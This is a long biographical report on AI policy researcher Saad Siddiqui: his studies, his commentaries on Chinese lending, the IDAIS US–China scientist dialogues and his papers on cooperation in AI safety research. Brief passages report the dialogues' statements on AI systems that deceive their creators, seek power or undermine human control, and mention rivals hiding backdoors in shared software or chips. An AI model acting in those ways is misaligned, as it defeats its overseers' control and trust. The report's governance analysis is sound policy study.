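# Saad Siddiqui: education, career and research on US–China AI safety at the Safe AI Forum

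## Who is Saad Siddiqui, and what does he do at the Safe AI Forum?

Saad Siddiqui is a Senior AI Policy Researcher at the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), where he works on cooperation between China and the West. SAIF is a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss extreme risks from AI, such as attacks on infrastructure, engineered pathogens and systems that escape human control. According to *Saad Siddiqui*, a short biography from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he supports SAIF's main programme, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and looks for issues on which the leading AI powers might agree. He previously earned degrees at Cambridge and Tsinghua, worked as a consultant in Singapore and held a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute.

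Almost all public information about Siddiqui's job at the Safe AI Forum (SAIF) comes from institutional biographies of a paragraph or two, which are hard to understand without some knowledge of SAIF and its meetings.

### The Safe AI Forum

SAIF began in 2023 as a project under FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. Ntchito's *Safe AI Forum (SAIF)*, a third-party profile, credits Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk with founding it late that year. The source is weak, but it is consistent with FAR.AI's own profiles, *Fynn Heide* and *Conor McGurk*, which list Heide as Executive Director and McGurk as Managing Director. Heide had studied technical AI progress and AI policy in China at GovAI, and before that researched Chinese data and technology policy at three consultancies and institutes. McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta and worked as a technology strategy consultant at Deloitte.

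As SAIF's fiscal sponsor, FAR.AI, an established charity, lent the project its legal status and administration until SAIF had charitable status of its own. FAR.AI always meant this to be temporary, according to its announcement *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). After SAIF obtained 501(c)(3) status, the American tax status for charities, the two teams moved SAIF's activities to the new organisation. FAR.AI announced on 1 May 2025 that the move was complete. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

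FAR.AI's profile *Saad Siddiqui* describes him in the past tense, as someone who "worked with us" on SAIF, because SAIF split from FAR.AI and he stayed with SAIF.

The Safe AI Forum describes its mission as global coordination to minimise extreme AI risks and share the benefits of AI. Besides running IDAIS, its staff research AI governance, advise other non-profits with similar aims and hold workshops. It seems to be a small organisation, as in late 2025 a staff member was advertising for what would be only its second operations generalist.

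### Track II talks and how IDAIS works

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. In a Track II dialogue, experts from different countries meet unofficially, without a mandate to negotiate. They can discuss a subject before their governments are ready to, or while their governments are barely speaking, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

The United States and China now hold both official and unofficial talks on AI safety. In September, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments had agreed to continue official talks and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. In November, the Brookings event *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) covered the future of the official dialogue and an emergency channel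 for incidents. When SAIF started, unofficial talks made up more of the dialogue between the two countries.

The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Russell is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang is the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. There have been five meetings so far.

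| Meeting | Date | Venue | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Ditchley Park | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Red lines that AI development should not cross |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | AI safety as a "global public good" |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Deception by AI systems and loss of human control |
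| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Accounts differ on where the first meeting was held. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which includes the text of the Venice statement, places it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its own AI summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the announcement published at the time by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, places it at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, which is surely right.

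A meeting lasts two to four days and produces a consensus statement, which the participants sign and SAIF publishes in English and Chinese. The talks are unofficial, but the organisers try to put the results in front of people who hold office. According to the summaries on the IDAIS website, the scientists in Beijing spent the first day on technical and governance discussions and settled the statement, then took it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. In Venice they presented their statement to policymakers, with the former Irish president Mary Robinson among the guests. In Shanghai they met Chinese officials again, along with executives of Chinese technology companies.

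The participants include people from industry and government as well as professors. Alongside Bengio, Yao, Russell and (from Beijing on) Geoffrey Hinton, the signatories have included Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, and Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body. Xue Lan, the dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Because many of the names recur, and because the signatories had all accepted an invitation to discuss extreme risk, their "consensus" doesn't show what the field as a whole thinks. It does show that prominent figures on both sides will sign the same specific statements, which is harder to arrange than it may seem.

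Those statements have become more exacting over the years. In Beijing the signatories wanted to prohibit systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. In Venice they called for emergency agreements and institutions, a framework requiring developers to demonstrate safety, and research into how parties could verify that others are keeping their commitments. In Shanghai they asked for red lines that an international body would help to verify, and argued that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control.

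The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, writes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that Track II statements, such as those from Ditchley and Beijing, informed later official negotiations. This modest description of their influence is probably accurate.

### What the London statement asked for

The most recent statement is also the most practical. SAIF hosted the London meeting with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a research group at the University of Oxford. The full text is in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a report from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR.

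The signatories' premise was that AI lowers the skill malicious people need to do harm and raises the amount of harm skilled ones can do. They predicted that within a year "non-state actors", from criminal groups to lone individuals, would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had held, even if those actors had minimal capacity of their own. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged. They expected the same pattern in biology, but more slowly.

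Above all, the signatories asked states to recognise this as a common threat and commit to preventing it, with particular responsibility falling on the United States and China. On cyberattacks, they wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one would be tested before release, and its wider release might have to wait. In the meantime, vetted defenders would get early access to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. The signatories wanted a legal compact to back these measures because they did not trust voluntary commitments to be enough. They considered delay especially important for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because developers cannot recall them once released. They also asked governments to harden hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and to share indicators of AI-enabled attacks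 across borders.

In their recommendations on biology, the signatories distinguished between models that a company keeps on its own servers and open-weight models, which it gives away. With the former, developers can check users' identities, monitor for misuse and train the model to refuse harmful requests. These controls are fragile on open-weight models, so the signatories recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. They acknowledged that filtering would only slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and would not be enough on its own. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and for tiered oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels.

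The London signatories took a different approach from Shanghai. They asked each leading AI jurisdiction to build its own capacity to evaluate models, and they focused on the danger from third parties who threaten everyone. Rivals can accept this more easily than foreign inspection of their laboratories. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) gives the same prominence to the common threat, and the experts Lim and Kok spoke to that September also saw room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity. The governments' proposed notification system resembles the information sharing that the scientists had requested five months earlier, though this does not establish that one led to the other. Still, the two countries seem to find it easiest to agree when outsiders threaten them both.

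### Siddiqui's part in the work

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Siddiqui looks for possible areas of agreement between the leading AI powers by analysing where their existing regulations overlap and by studying relevant historical analogies. Overlapping regulations are a sensible place to look because a government gives up less when it promises a rival something it already requires of its own companies.

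His role in the dialogues is less clear. AIGI says he "supports" them, which could mean anything from writing briefing papers to handling logistics. The IDAIS website lists him among the signatories for Venice and Shanghai, near the end of each list with his SAIF colleagues, but not for Oxford or Beijing. It doesn't attribute any passage of either statement he signed to him, and a signature alone isn't enough to credit him with the contents.

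He has held two titles at SAIF. The earliest firm date is 26 April 2025, when SCAI's *Saad SIDDIQUI* (2025), on the Singapore government's conference site, listed him as "AI Policy Researcher". The site also places SAIF in the UK, though it is legally an American charity. FAR.AI's profile gives the same title and mentions SAIF's independence, so FAR.AI must have written or revised it in 2025 or later. AIGI's biography and the Foresight Institute's *Saad Siddiqui*, both undated, also give this title.

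The IDAIS website lists Siddiqui as "Senior AI Policy Researcher" for both Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. SAIF probably added the Venice title later, when it applied his current title to every list, because the Singapore site gave a different title seven months after Venice. The same IDAIS page reports the Shanghai meeting and lists a fifth as planned for early 2026, so SAIF was probably using the senior title before the London meeting in April 2026. That would put the promotion between April 2025 and April 2026. This estimate depends on the Singapore biography, which could have been out of date when it was posted.

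MATS's page *Saad Siddiqui* also lists the senior title and describes his focus as Chinese policy. MATS is a research training programme that pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors. Siddiqui, Heide and Isabella Duan are the three mentors in an undated stream called *Safe AI Forum*. Their fellows can draft proposals for international agreements, study how advanced AI will affect geopolitics, work on verification, or join an existing research project with experts abroad. In the first week, the mentors offer a shortlist of projects and the fellow scopes them. They settle on one in the second week. Applicants should already understand Chinese AI governance and the main categories of frontier risk. Another SAIF stream at MATS, also called *Safe AI Forum*, covers joint testing and the handling of AI incidents, and lists only Yawen Duan as a mentor.

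Siddiqui is also a research affiliate of AIGI, which works closely with SAIF. AIGI co-hosted the London meeting, and its director, Robert Trager, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. AIGI does not list separate duties for Siddiqui. He has also given a talk on AI policy and AI policy careers for a more general audience at Lorong AI, a venue in Singapore. Luma's undated listing, *Fireside Chat on AI Policy*, shows that all 50 places were taken.

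His other recorded contribution is to the Singapore Consensus, in which researchers from companies, universities, governments and civil society set out the technical problems that AI safety research should tackle first. It came out of a conference that Singapore organised in April 2025. A second conference in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). The new edition keeps the first edition's three areas (assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use) and adds a fourth, preparing society for failures and misuse, on the grounds that prevention alone was not working. It presents these as scientific priorities and expressly not as policy.

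Siddiqui contributed to both editions. The 2026 edition had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, all taking part as individuals, and it lists him as a general contributor, not as a member of the steering committee or writing team. The four founders of IDAIS, Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang, all sit on the steering committee. Casper and Mindermann's July 2026 publication is also the latest dated source that places Siddiqui at SAIF, and there is no public sign that he has moved since.

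## What did Siddiqui study, and what did he do before AI policy?

Siddiqui has a bachelor's degree in politics and anthropology from Cambridge and a master's in global affairs from Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he also took an intensive Mandarin course. He later worked in Singapore as a management consultant at Bain and Company. As an undergraduate, he seems to have spent a summer at a Singapore research institute and written three commentaries on Chinese lending and investment in Asia, his earliest known writing on China.

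His professional biographies give no dates for any of this. The dates for his degrees come from the author notes of a Muhammad Saad Siddiqui, who wrote for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, which studies Southeast Asia. That author was studying politics and anthropology at Cambridge in August 2020, according to the note under Siddiqui (2020), and was about to become a Schwarzman Scholar at Tsinghua, according to Fulcrum's *Muhammad Saad Siddiqui*, a page on the institute's commentary site. No source explicitly identifies him as the SAIF researcher. This report infers that he is because two people are unlikely to share this name and this pair of degrees.

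### Cambridge, Tsinghua and Bain

Siddiqui was in Cambridge's class of 2021 and went straight on to the Schwarzman Scholars class of 2022. The programme, founded by the investor Stephen Schwarzman, pays for a one-year master's degree at Tsinghua and aims to train students to become "effective links between China and the rest of the world" (Schwarzman Scholars, 2020). It chose 154 people from more than 3,600 applicants, and they enrolled in August 2021. Xue Lan was the dean who welcomed them, and his name later appeared alongside Siddiqui's on the Venice and Shanghai statements.

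The Schwarzman Scholars program focuses on China, global affairs and leadership. Its *A Curriculum for the 21st Century* (2022) describes the courses at about the time Siddiqui finished. All students took a survey of global affairs, a course on forty years of political, economic and social reform in China, and a leadership class of their choice. The electives included Chinese political institutions, taught jointly by Susan Shirk of the University of California, San Diego, and Meng Tianguang of Tsinghua. Others covered Asian regional security and newer global problems such as climate change and AI. Siddiqui could have studied AI policy there, but no source lists the courses he took.

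Each student also had to complete a capstone, which could be an individual research paper, case study or policy analysis, or a group project with a local organisation. Topics in Siddiqui's year ranged from healthcare in China to counter-terrorism in Burkina Faso. His biographies don't mention his own capstone, which would be better evidence of his interests in 2022 than the course list. The class graduated on 26 June 2022 in a ceremony held partly online, as Schwarzman Scholars (2022) reported.

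The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that Siddiqui completed the Inter-University Program for Chinese Language Studies (IUP), also at Tsinghua. IUP is an American-sponsored programme, founded in 1963, that teaches Mandarin to academics and professionals. Students spend four hours a day in class, two of them one-to-one and the rest in groups of no more than three. They are expected to prepare for another four to six hours, and they pledge to speak only Chinese in classes and activities. A former director recalled that students typically went from an intermediate to an advanced level in nine to twelve months. But IUP also runs eight-week summer sessions, and Siddiqui's biographies don't say which session he took or how good his Mandarin became. Even a short stay would have been useful preparation for work on Chinese policy, where many of the documents never appear in English.

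At Bain, Siddiqui worked for large companies operating across Asia, in consumer goods and advanced semiconductor manufacturing. His biographies don't name the clients or describe the projects. The semiconductor work is closest to his later subject, since advanced chips are what the United States most wants to keep from Chinese AI developers, but saying it led him there would be a guess. If he graduated with his class in June 2022, he can't have stayed at Bain very long, because his consulting work and his fellowship at GovAI both fell in the 26 months or so before he signed the Venice statement in September 2024.

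### Three commentaries for ISEAS

From June to August 2020, before his final year at Cambridge, Siddiqui interned in the ISEAS Myanmar Studies Programme. His first commentary, *India and China*, came out on 5 August and is about how India should respond to China's much larger presence in Myanmar. Think China, a Singapore magazine, republished it twelve days later.

Siddiqui first shows that India can't win by outspending China. Chinese investment in Myanmar since 1988 was US$21 billion, about 27 times India's US$771 million. India did especially poorly in 2019, when he puts Chinese investment at US$496 million, nearly 170 times India's. India had also just sent Myanmar medical supplies worth US$900,000 for the pandemic, while some estimates put Chinese aid at US$4.5 million.

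He therefore recommended that India cooperate with China on selected projects. India refused to join anything under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending for and building infrastructure abroad. But it had accepted a gas pipeline from Myanmar's Rakhine State to the Chinese province of Yunnan. Korean, Chinese, Indian and Singaporean companies invested in the pipeline, which runs beside an oil pipeline that China financed under the Belt and Road. Siddiqui thought a planned railway from Kunming to Mandalay offered a similar opportunity. If India connected it to its own northeast, Indian goods would have another route into Southeast and East Asia. He also saw a chance to revive a proposed corridor from Kunming to Kolkata, which had stalled after China tried to bring it into the Belt and Road in 2015, because China had since taken it off the list of Belt and Road projects.

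The pipeline is a good precedent for joint investment, but a weaker one for the railway. Owning a share of a pipeline in another country is a fairly limited commitment, whereas the railway would have connected India's own border region to a line that China built. Siddiqui was writing shortly after clashes on the disputed Sino-Indian border had killed 20 Indian soldiers. He acknowledges that relations were poor and expects rivalry to remain the norm, but he doesn't discuss what the link might mean for India's security, which would probably have been an Indian official's first concern.

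The other two commentaries appeared in January 2021 and concern Chinese lending. *Official Chinese Lending*, dated 18 January, draws on a Boston University database that tracks loans to governments by China's two main policy banks, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China (Siddiqui, 2021). According to the database, their annual lending fell from US$75 billion in 2016 to US$4 billion in 2019. Siddiqui reports that other observers questioned the size of the fall because the database left out commercial and state-owned banks, and some thought the lending had moved to them. He concludes only that official lending had declined, without committing to an amount.

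His explanation is that China was learning from its mistakes. Its lenders had judged loans by each project's expected earnings and paid too little attention to whether the borrowing country could repay. Many projects still earned less than expected. He cites one estimate that a quarter of Chinese lending was under renegotiation, and another that up to half was "hidden", which left lenders unsure how much a borrower already owed to others. China had responded by setting up an agency in 2018 to coordinate aid and lending, and by adopting a framework in 2019 for assessing a country's total debt, much like those of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. It had also joined a G20 scheme to suspend repayments during the pandemic, and had deferred US$2.1 billion by November 2020.

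This is plausible, but if lending peaked in 2016, it was already falling before either reform, so the reforms can't have started the decline. The reforms and the decline may both have come from disappointment with bad loans, which is closer to what Siddiqui argues, but the commentary contains no direct evidence of the banks' reasoning.

Siddiqui expected borrowers in Southeast Asia to face stricter standards, as Kenya and Uganda already did over their railways, but he did not expect China to cancel projects it had planned in the region. Later figures support the general direction of his forecast, at least in Africa. The China-Global South Project, a news and research organisation, reports that newer Boston University data show China moving from large government loans for African infrastructure towards direct investment, equipment trade and other kinds of finance.

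### The debt-trap argument

The remaining commentary, *BRI's 'Debt Trap Diplomacy'* (2020), is the most argumentative of the three. Published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, it traces the phrase "debt trap diplomacy" to the Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney in 2017. The accusation is that China lends to countries it knows cannot repay so that it can take over ports, grids or other key infrastructure in exchange for debt relief. Economists call such an exchange a debt-for-equity swap. Mike Pompeo, then the US Secretary of State, repeated the accusation in Sri Lanka in late 2020.

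In Fulcrum's *Seeing Through Smoke*, Siddiqui answers that swaps rarely happen. A study of 130 cases had found two, involving the port of Hambantota in Sri Lanka and the national electricity grid in Laos. He also doubts that China could carry out such a plan, because more than 40 government agencies, not counting state-owned companies, were involved in its development lending, and their interests often clashed. Borrowers also had their own plans. In Sri Lanka, he writes, the local elite initiated the swap for domestic reasons.

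China financed many projects that looked unlikely to pay, and Siddiqui traces this partly to how its development banks had lent to local governments at home since the 1990s. The banks would bundle a necessary but unprofitable project with a profitable one, whose returns would cover the losses. A doubtful railway in Laos makes more sense if the same lenders are also financing hydropower there. He attributes much of the rest to inexperience, and points out that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have also made over-optimistic forecasts and backed projects that served local elites.

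Siddiqui concedes that dependence on one lender is risky. China held about half the debt of Laos and Cambodia, and policymakers in Myanmar worried that their reliance on Chinese diplomatic support over the Rohingya crisis made Chinese investment harder to refuse. He also acknowledges that China might want leverage over borrowers, or preferential access to their resources, more than any particular port, but he calls this a "much more tenuous" argument that people rarely make.

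Siddiqui moves on too quickly. Two swaps in 130 cases is good evidence against a policy of seizing assets, but very little evidence about leverage, because a lender with leverage may never need to seize anything. The ratio is also less reassuring for his readers in Southeast Asia than it seems, since one of the swaps had taken place in Laos only a few months earlier. His other commentary that month opens with the Laos swap, in which China Southern Power Grid took a controlling stake in the national grid in exchange for debt relief when the country was close to default.

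Within weeks, the American scholars Brautigam and Rithmire (2021) took a similar overall view in *The Chinese 'Debt Trap' is a myth*, arguing that the story misrepresents both China and its borrowers. The loan data that researchers have published since then are a better test of that view.

Darren Cheong, a researcher at ISEAS, ran one such test for Southeast Asia in 2022, published on the institute's site as *Chinese 'Debt Traps' in Southeast Asia*. He used a dataset of projects that China approved between 2000 and 2017, compiled by AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary. China's loans were expensive, with average interest rates of 3.2 per cent on loans that count as aid and 3.6 per cent on the rest, compared with 1.3 and 2.8 per cent for the World Bank's equivalents. Cheong's explanation is that China had large foreign reserves earning about 3 per cent, mostly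 in US government bonds, and wanted a better commercial return. The differences between countries also fit a debt trap poorly, because Laos and Cambodia, which owed so much of their debt to China, paid lower rates on their non-aid loans than Indonesia or Vietnam did.

The evidence on collateral is harder to dismiss. Cheong found 54 loans, worth US$23.9 billion, that gave China a claim on something the borrower had pledged if it defaulted. About 95 per cent of that lending went into energy, mining, transport and communications, all strategic sectors. Lenders usually preferred claims on income to claims on infrastructure. For a US$3.63 billion loan towards the China–Laos railway, Laos pledged revenue from a bauxite mine and three potash mines. A loan for the gas pipeline that Siddiqui had held up as a model for India was secured on the pipeline's future revenue. Cheong concluded that the evidence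 did not support the idea of a deliberate trap, but that the way China protected itself against default could still have strategic effects. He had no information on collateral for most projects, and his data end three years before the Laotian grid deal.

*How China Collateralizes* (2025), by Gelpern, Haddad, Horn and colleagues, draws on much more data. According to William & Mary's *W&M's AidData a driving force behind report on lending practices* (2025), the data cover 620 secured loans and similar transactions over 22 years, worth US$418 billion, and AidData released 371 of the contracts alongside the study. The study confirms that Chinese lenders rarely take infrastructure as collateral. Instead, the borrower agrees to route its export earnings through a bank account that the lender controls, often in China, and the lender can draw on the cash if payments stop. More than 60 per cent of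 the secured loans rely on commodities, such as oil or copper, that are unrelated to the project, according to SCCEI's *How China Collateralizes*, a Stanford summary of the study. About half share their collateral with other loans, in arrangements that can last 15 to 20 years.

In low-income countries that export commodities, the average balance in these accounts exceeds 20 per cent of what the government and its state-owned companies pay each year on their foreign debts. The borrower can't spend that money on public services or use it to pay other creditors, and outsiders may not know it exists.

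Siddiqui was therefore right that China does not generally lend in order to take over ports and power grids, and the evidence for this is much better now than when he wrote. But the possibility he set aside as tenuous has turned out to be more serious. Chinese lenders have considerable power over some borrowers' finances from the day the loan begins. The contracts suggest that lenders want this power mainly to ensure repayment, but can't show whether Beijing also uses it to win political favours.

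## How did Siddiqui come to AI governance, and what has he argued?

Siddiqui's earliest known work on AI was his Winter Fellowship at GovAI, where he studied how China and the West might cooperate on AI safety. He has worked on much the same question since. In 2025 he published two papers with colleagues, one on what American and Chinese AI policies have in common and one on which kinds of safety research rivals can share without much danger to themselves. He has argued in an interview that agreements between the two countries will depend on verification, meaning ways for each to check that the other is complying.

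### The GovAI fellowship

GovAI fellows spend three months on a research project with a supervisor. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up*, they come from various disciplines, and some use the time to enter a field entirely new to them.

Siddiqui's biographies don't date his fellowship or state explicitly whether it came before or after his consulting job at Bain. It probably came after, because the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biography lists SAIF, GovAI, Bain, Tsinghua and Cambridge in reverse chronological order. The Singapore conference biography mentions Bain first but doesn't seem to follow a strict order. Two winters passed between his graduation and the Venice statement, and 2023–24 is the better guess for the fellowship because it leaves more time for Bain.

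That date would also fit the first of his two papers, for which he and his co-authors collected documents in April 2024. The paper and the fellowship share a subject, and two of his co-authors, Stephen Clare and Aris Richardson, gave GovAI as their affiliation. GovAI's *Team* page lists a third, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, as a member of its board of directors. The project may well have started during the fellowship, but this evidence is circumstantial.

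### What American and Chinese AI policies have in common

Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues published this project's recommendations in January 2025 as a report, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*. A research paper from the same project, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, followed in May, with Siddiqui again as first author.

The authors searched each country's existing documents for subjects on which talks had a good chance of making progress. They gathered 44 documents, made up of government policies and AI companies' governance documents. To compare them, they adapted the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection of AI laws and policies sorted by subject. Between April and June 2024, they read the documents in their original languages and coded each one for the risks it raised and the ways of governing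 AI it favoured.

They found strong or moderate overlap on several concerns and approaches. Both countries worried about unreliable systems and algorithms that are opaque to users, and both thought that governments should consult many different groups and that AI could itself improve safety. These categories are broad, and almost any government would say it wants reliable AI, so the overlap doesn't show that the two countries would accept the same rule. It does rule out some bad choices of topic, such as a risk that only one of them recognises.

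Siddiqui and his colleagues made four recommendations, each for different participants:

- The two governments should strengthen their official dialogue on national security matters, including how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep those capabilities from non-state actors.
- Governments and companies should explore technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They could do this through an existing standards body or a new one.
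- International industry groups should bring in Chinese companies, or set up separate talks with them, particularly on content provenance.
- Track II dialogues should take up new approaches to safety on which American and Chinese views may already be close.

Content provenance, the recording of where a piece of media came from, is a good example of this. Since January 2023, Chinese regulations have required labels on some AI-generated content. In July 2023, several leading developers in the United States promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar tools. Both countries recognised the problem, but the two governments would have struggled to agree on a common law because China had made labelling a legal duty and the United States had left it to companies.

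A label on an AI-generated image is only useful if the website showing the image can read it, and images made with Chinese software often appear on American websites. Chinese and American companies therefore need a shared format, such as a watermark that a machine can detect or a cryptographically signed record attached to the file. They can agree on a format without revealing how their models work, which is presumably why the recommendation is for industry.

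The example also shows the weakness of choosing topics this way. Labelling images is easy to discuss partly because so little depends on it, and it would do nothing about engineered pathogens or a loss of control over AI. Siddiqui and his co-authors acknowledge looking at the problem from "one specific angle" and setting aside topics that were too sensitive or too closely linked to existing disputes. This makes their list more practical, but it excludes some of the subjects on which an agreement would matter most.

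Their evidence also soon became outdated. The report appeared on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, the main federal policy on the subject when the authors were collecting documents.

### Which research can rivals share?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the dangers of cooperation. Siddiqui is the second of 22 authors but is credited with contributing equally with Ben Bucknall, an Oxford researcher. The other authors include Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, who had both signed IDAIS statements.

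Siddiqui and his co-authors first show that rivals have often shared sensitive technology when it suited them. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States stood to benefit if Soviet weapons were less likely to go off by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Countries could share AI safety techniques in the same way, if they can explain them without revealing much else.

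Researchers were already cooperating more than their governments were. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers had no foreign co-authors at all. Existing safeguards mostly tell academics and companies to check who their partners are and whether export controls apply. Bucknall and colleagues thought these rules paid too little attention to the technology itself, so they proposed four risks to consider:

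- Safety research could make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on human feedback, for instance, makes it better behaved but also more useful.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could expose other secrets. Two countries can't jointly study how AI might attack a power grid without discussing how the grid works.
- It could give a rival the chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

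They then rated these risks for four research areas where cooperation was already emerging or had prominent supporters: verification (ways to check claims about AI systems), protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (including shared computers and software), and evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
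|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols rank highest because they mostly record what everyone already knows, and nobody needs access to anyone else's systems to write them. One possible project is a common definition of an "AI incident", with rules about what a country should report, to whom, and how serious an event must be to require a report. The authors warn that countries and companies have used international standards to favour themselves, citing an example involving Chinese companies, but they consider such abuse the exception.

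Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations are awkward because finding out the worst a model can do requires techniques that bring out its full ability, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. Tests involving biological weapons or cyberattacks also draw on specialist knowledge that neither government wants to share. The authors think cooperation on evaluations is still possible if it stays with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased content.

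The ratings are the authors' own judgements, with no measurements to support them. The authors left estimating the benefits of cooperation in each area to later research. A government can therefore use the table to see where it has least to lose, but not to judge whether a project is worth doing.

Guest and Williams (2024) had asked a similar question about unofficial talks a year earlier in *Topics for track IIs*. They worried that participants might spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal what their own side's systems could do. Bucknall and colleagues cite this work and apply similar caution to joint research, where partners may share software and equipment as well as ideas.

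### Why verification matters to him

A verifier checks whether a company's claim is true, such as that it used a particular dataset to train its model, whereas an evaluator might try to discover what data the company used. Because the parties to verification can decide in advance which claims to check, they have some control over what they reveal.

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train a model above a certain size without telling the other. Each would want to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were, and whether anyone was using them for a very large training run. Inspectors could visit data centres, or the chips could keep tamper-resistant records of their own use. Spot checks on chip shipments would provide a backup if someone tampered with those records.

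Bucknall and colleagues described research on audits whose results outsiders can confirm and on reliable ways to identify AI-generated media. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, has a long history in ordinary software, but they judged it badly underdeveloped for language models. They also said that methods for checking the use of computing power were at an early stage.

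The overall rating hides the fact that verification is most intrusive when it checks computing power, which is what a treaty on large models would most need to check. Designing tamper-resistant chips together could require detailed knowledge of each side's hardware, and a rival that helped design the checks could build in a backdoor. Inspectors in a data centre would also see its security systems. The authors suggest developing the technology in public and paying people to find flaws, which would help with backdoors but wouldn't prevent inspectors from seeing the security systems.

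Siddiqui makes a stronger case for verification in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026). The centre, at Fudan University in Shanghai, posted it on 25 March 2026 with a note that he was giving his personal opinions. He probably gave the interview some months earlier, because he describes the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as recent and says the code "will apply" to companies selling there. The final code came out in July 2025.

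In the interview he argues that future agreements between the United States and China on the use of advanced AI will "hinge critically" on trustworthy verification, because the two countries trust each other so little. He considers the risks of working together on verification fairly low and the potential gains large. The paper had claimed only that the risks were fairly low. It rated protocols as safer than verification, so his preference for verification must come from what he thinks it would make possible.

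He draws a comparison with nuclear arms control and the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another using sensors of an agreed resolution. The treaty is a good example of how to limit what an inspector sees. But while verification lets countries with little trust in each other make an agreement, it can't make them stay in it. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

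Siddiqui has also led a project with Isabella Duan, a colleague at SAIF, on "conditional commitments" between states, according to Future Impact's *AI Policy*. A country making such a commitment promises to act if some condition holds, for example if its rival does the same. Verification would matter too, since someone has to establish that the condition holds.

His other main proposal in the interview was more joint testing between AI institutes and national laboratories. An international network of AI safety institutes already did some of this, but Siddiqui also wanted arrangements between pairs or small groups of countries, such as Singapore, China and Britain. He hoped they would develop a common vocabulary for AI risks and the ability to test for them.

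This is in tension with the paper, which had put evaluations among the harder areas. The two positions are compatible if the first tests avoid weapons and cyberattacks, but such tests would reveal little about the catastrophic risks that concern him most. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment and one of Siddiqui's co-authors on the paper, suggests a way around this problem in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). The two countries would discuss how to organise tests for extreme risks, but would not share the prompts that extract sensitive information or any specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

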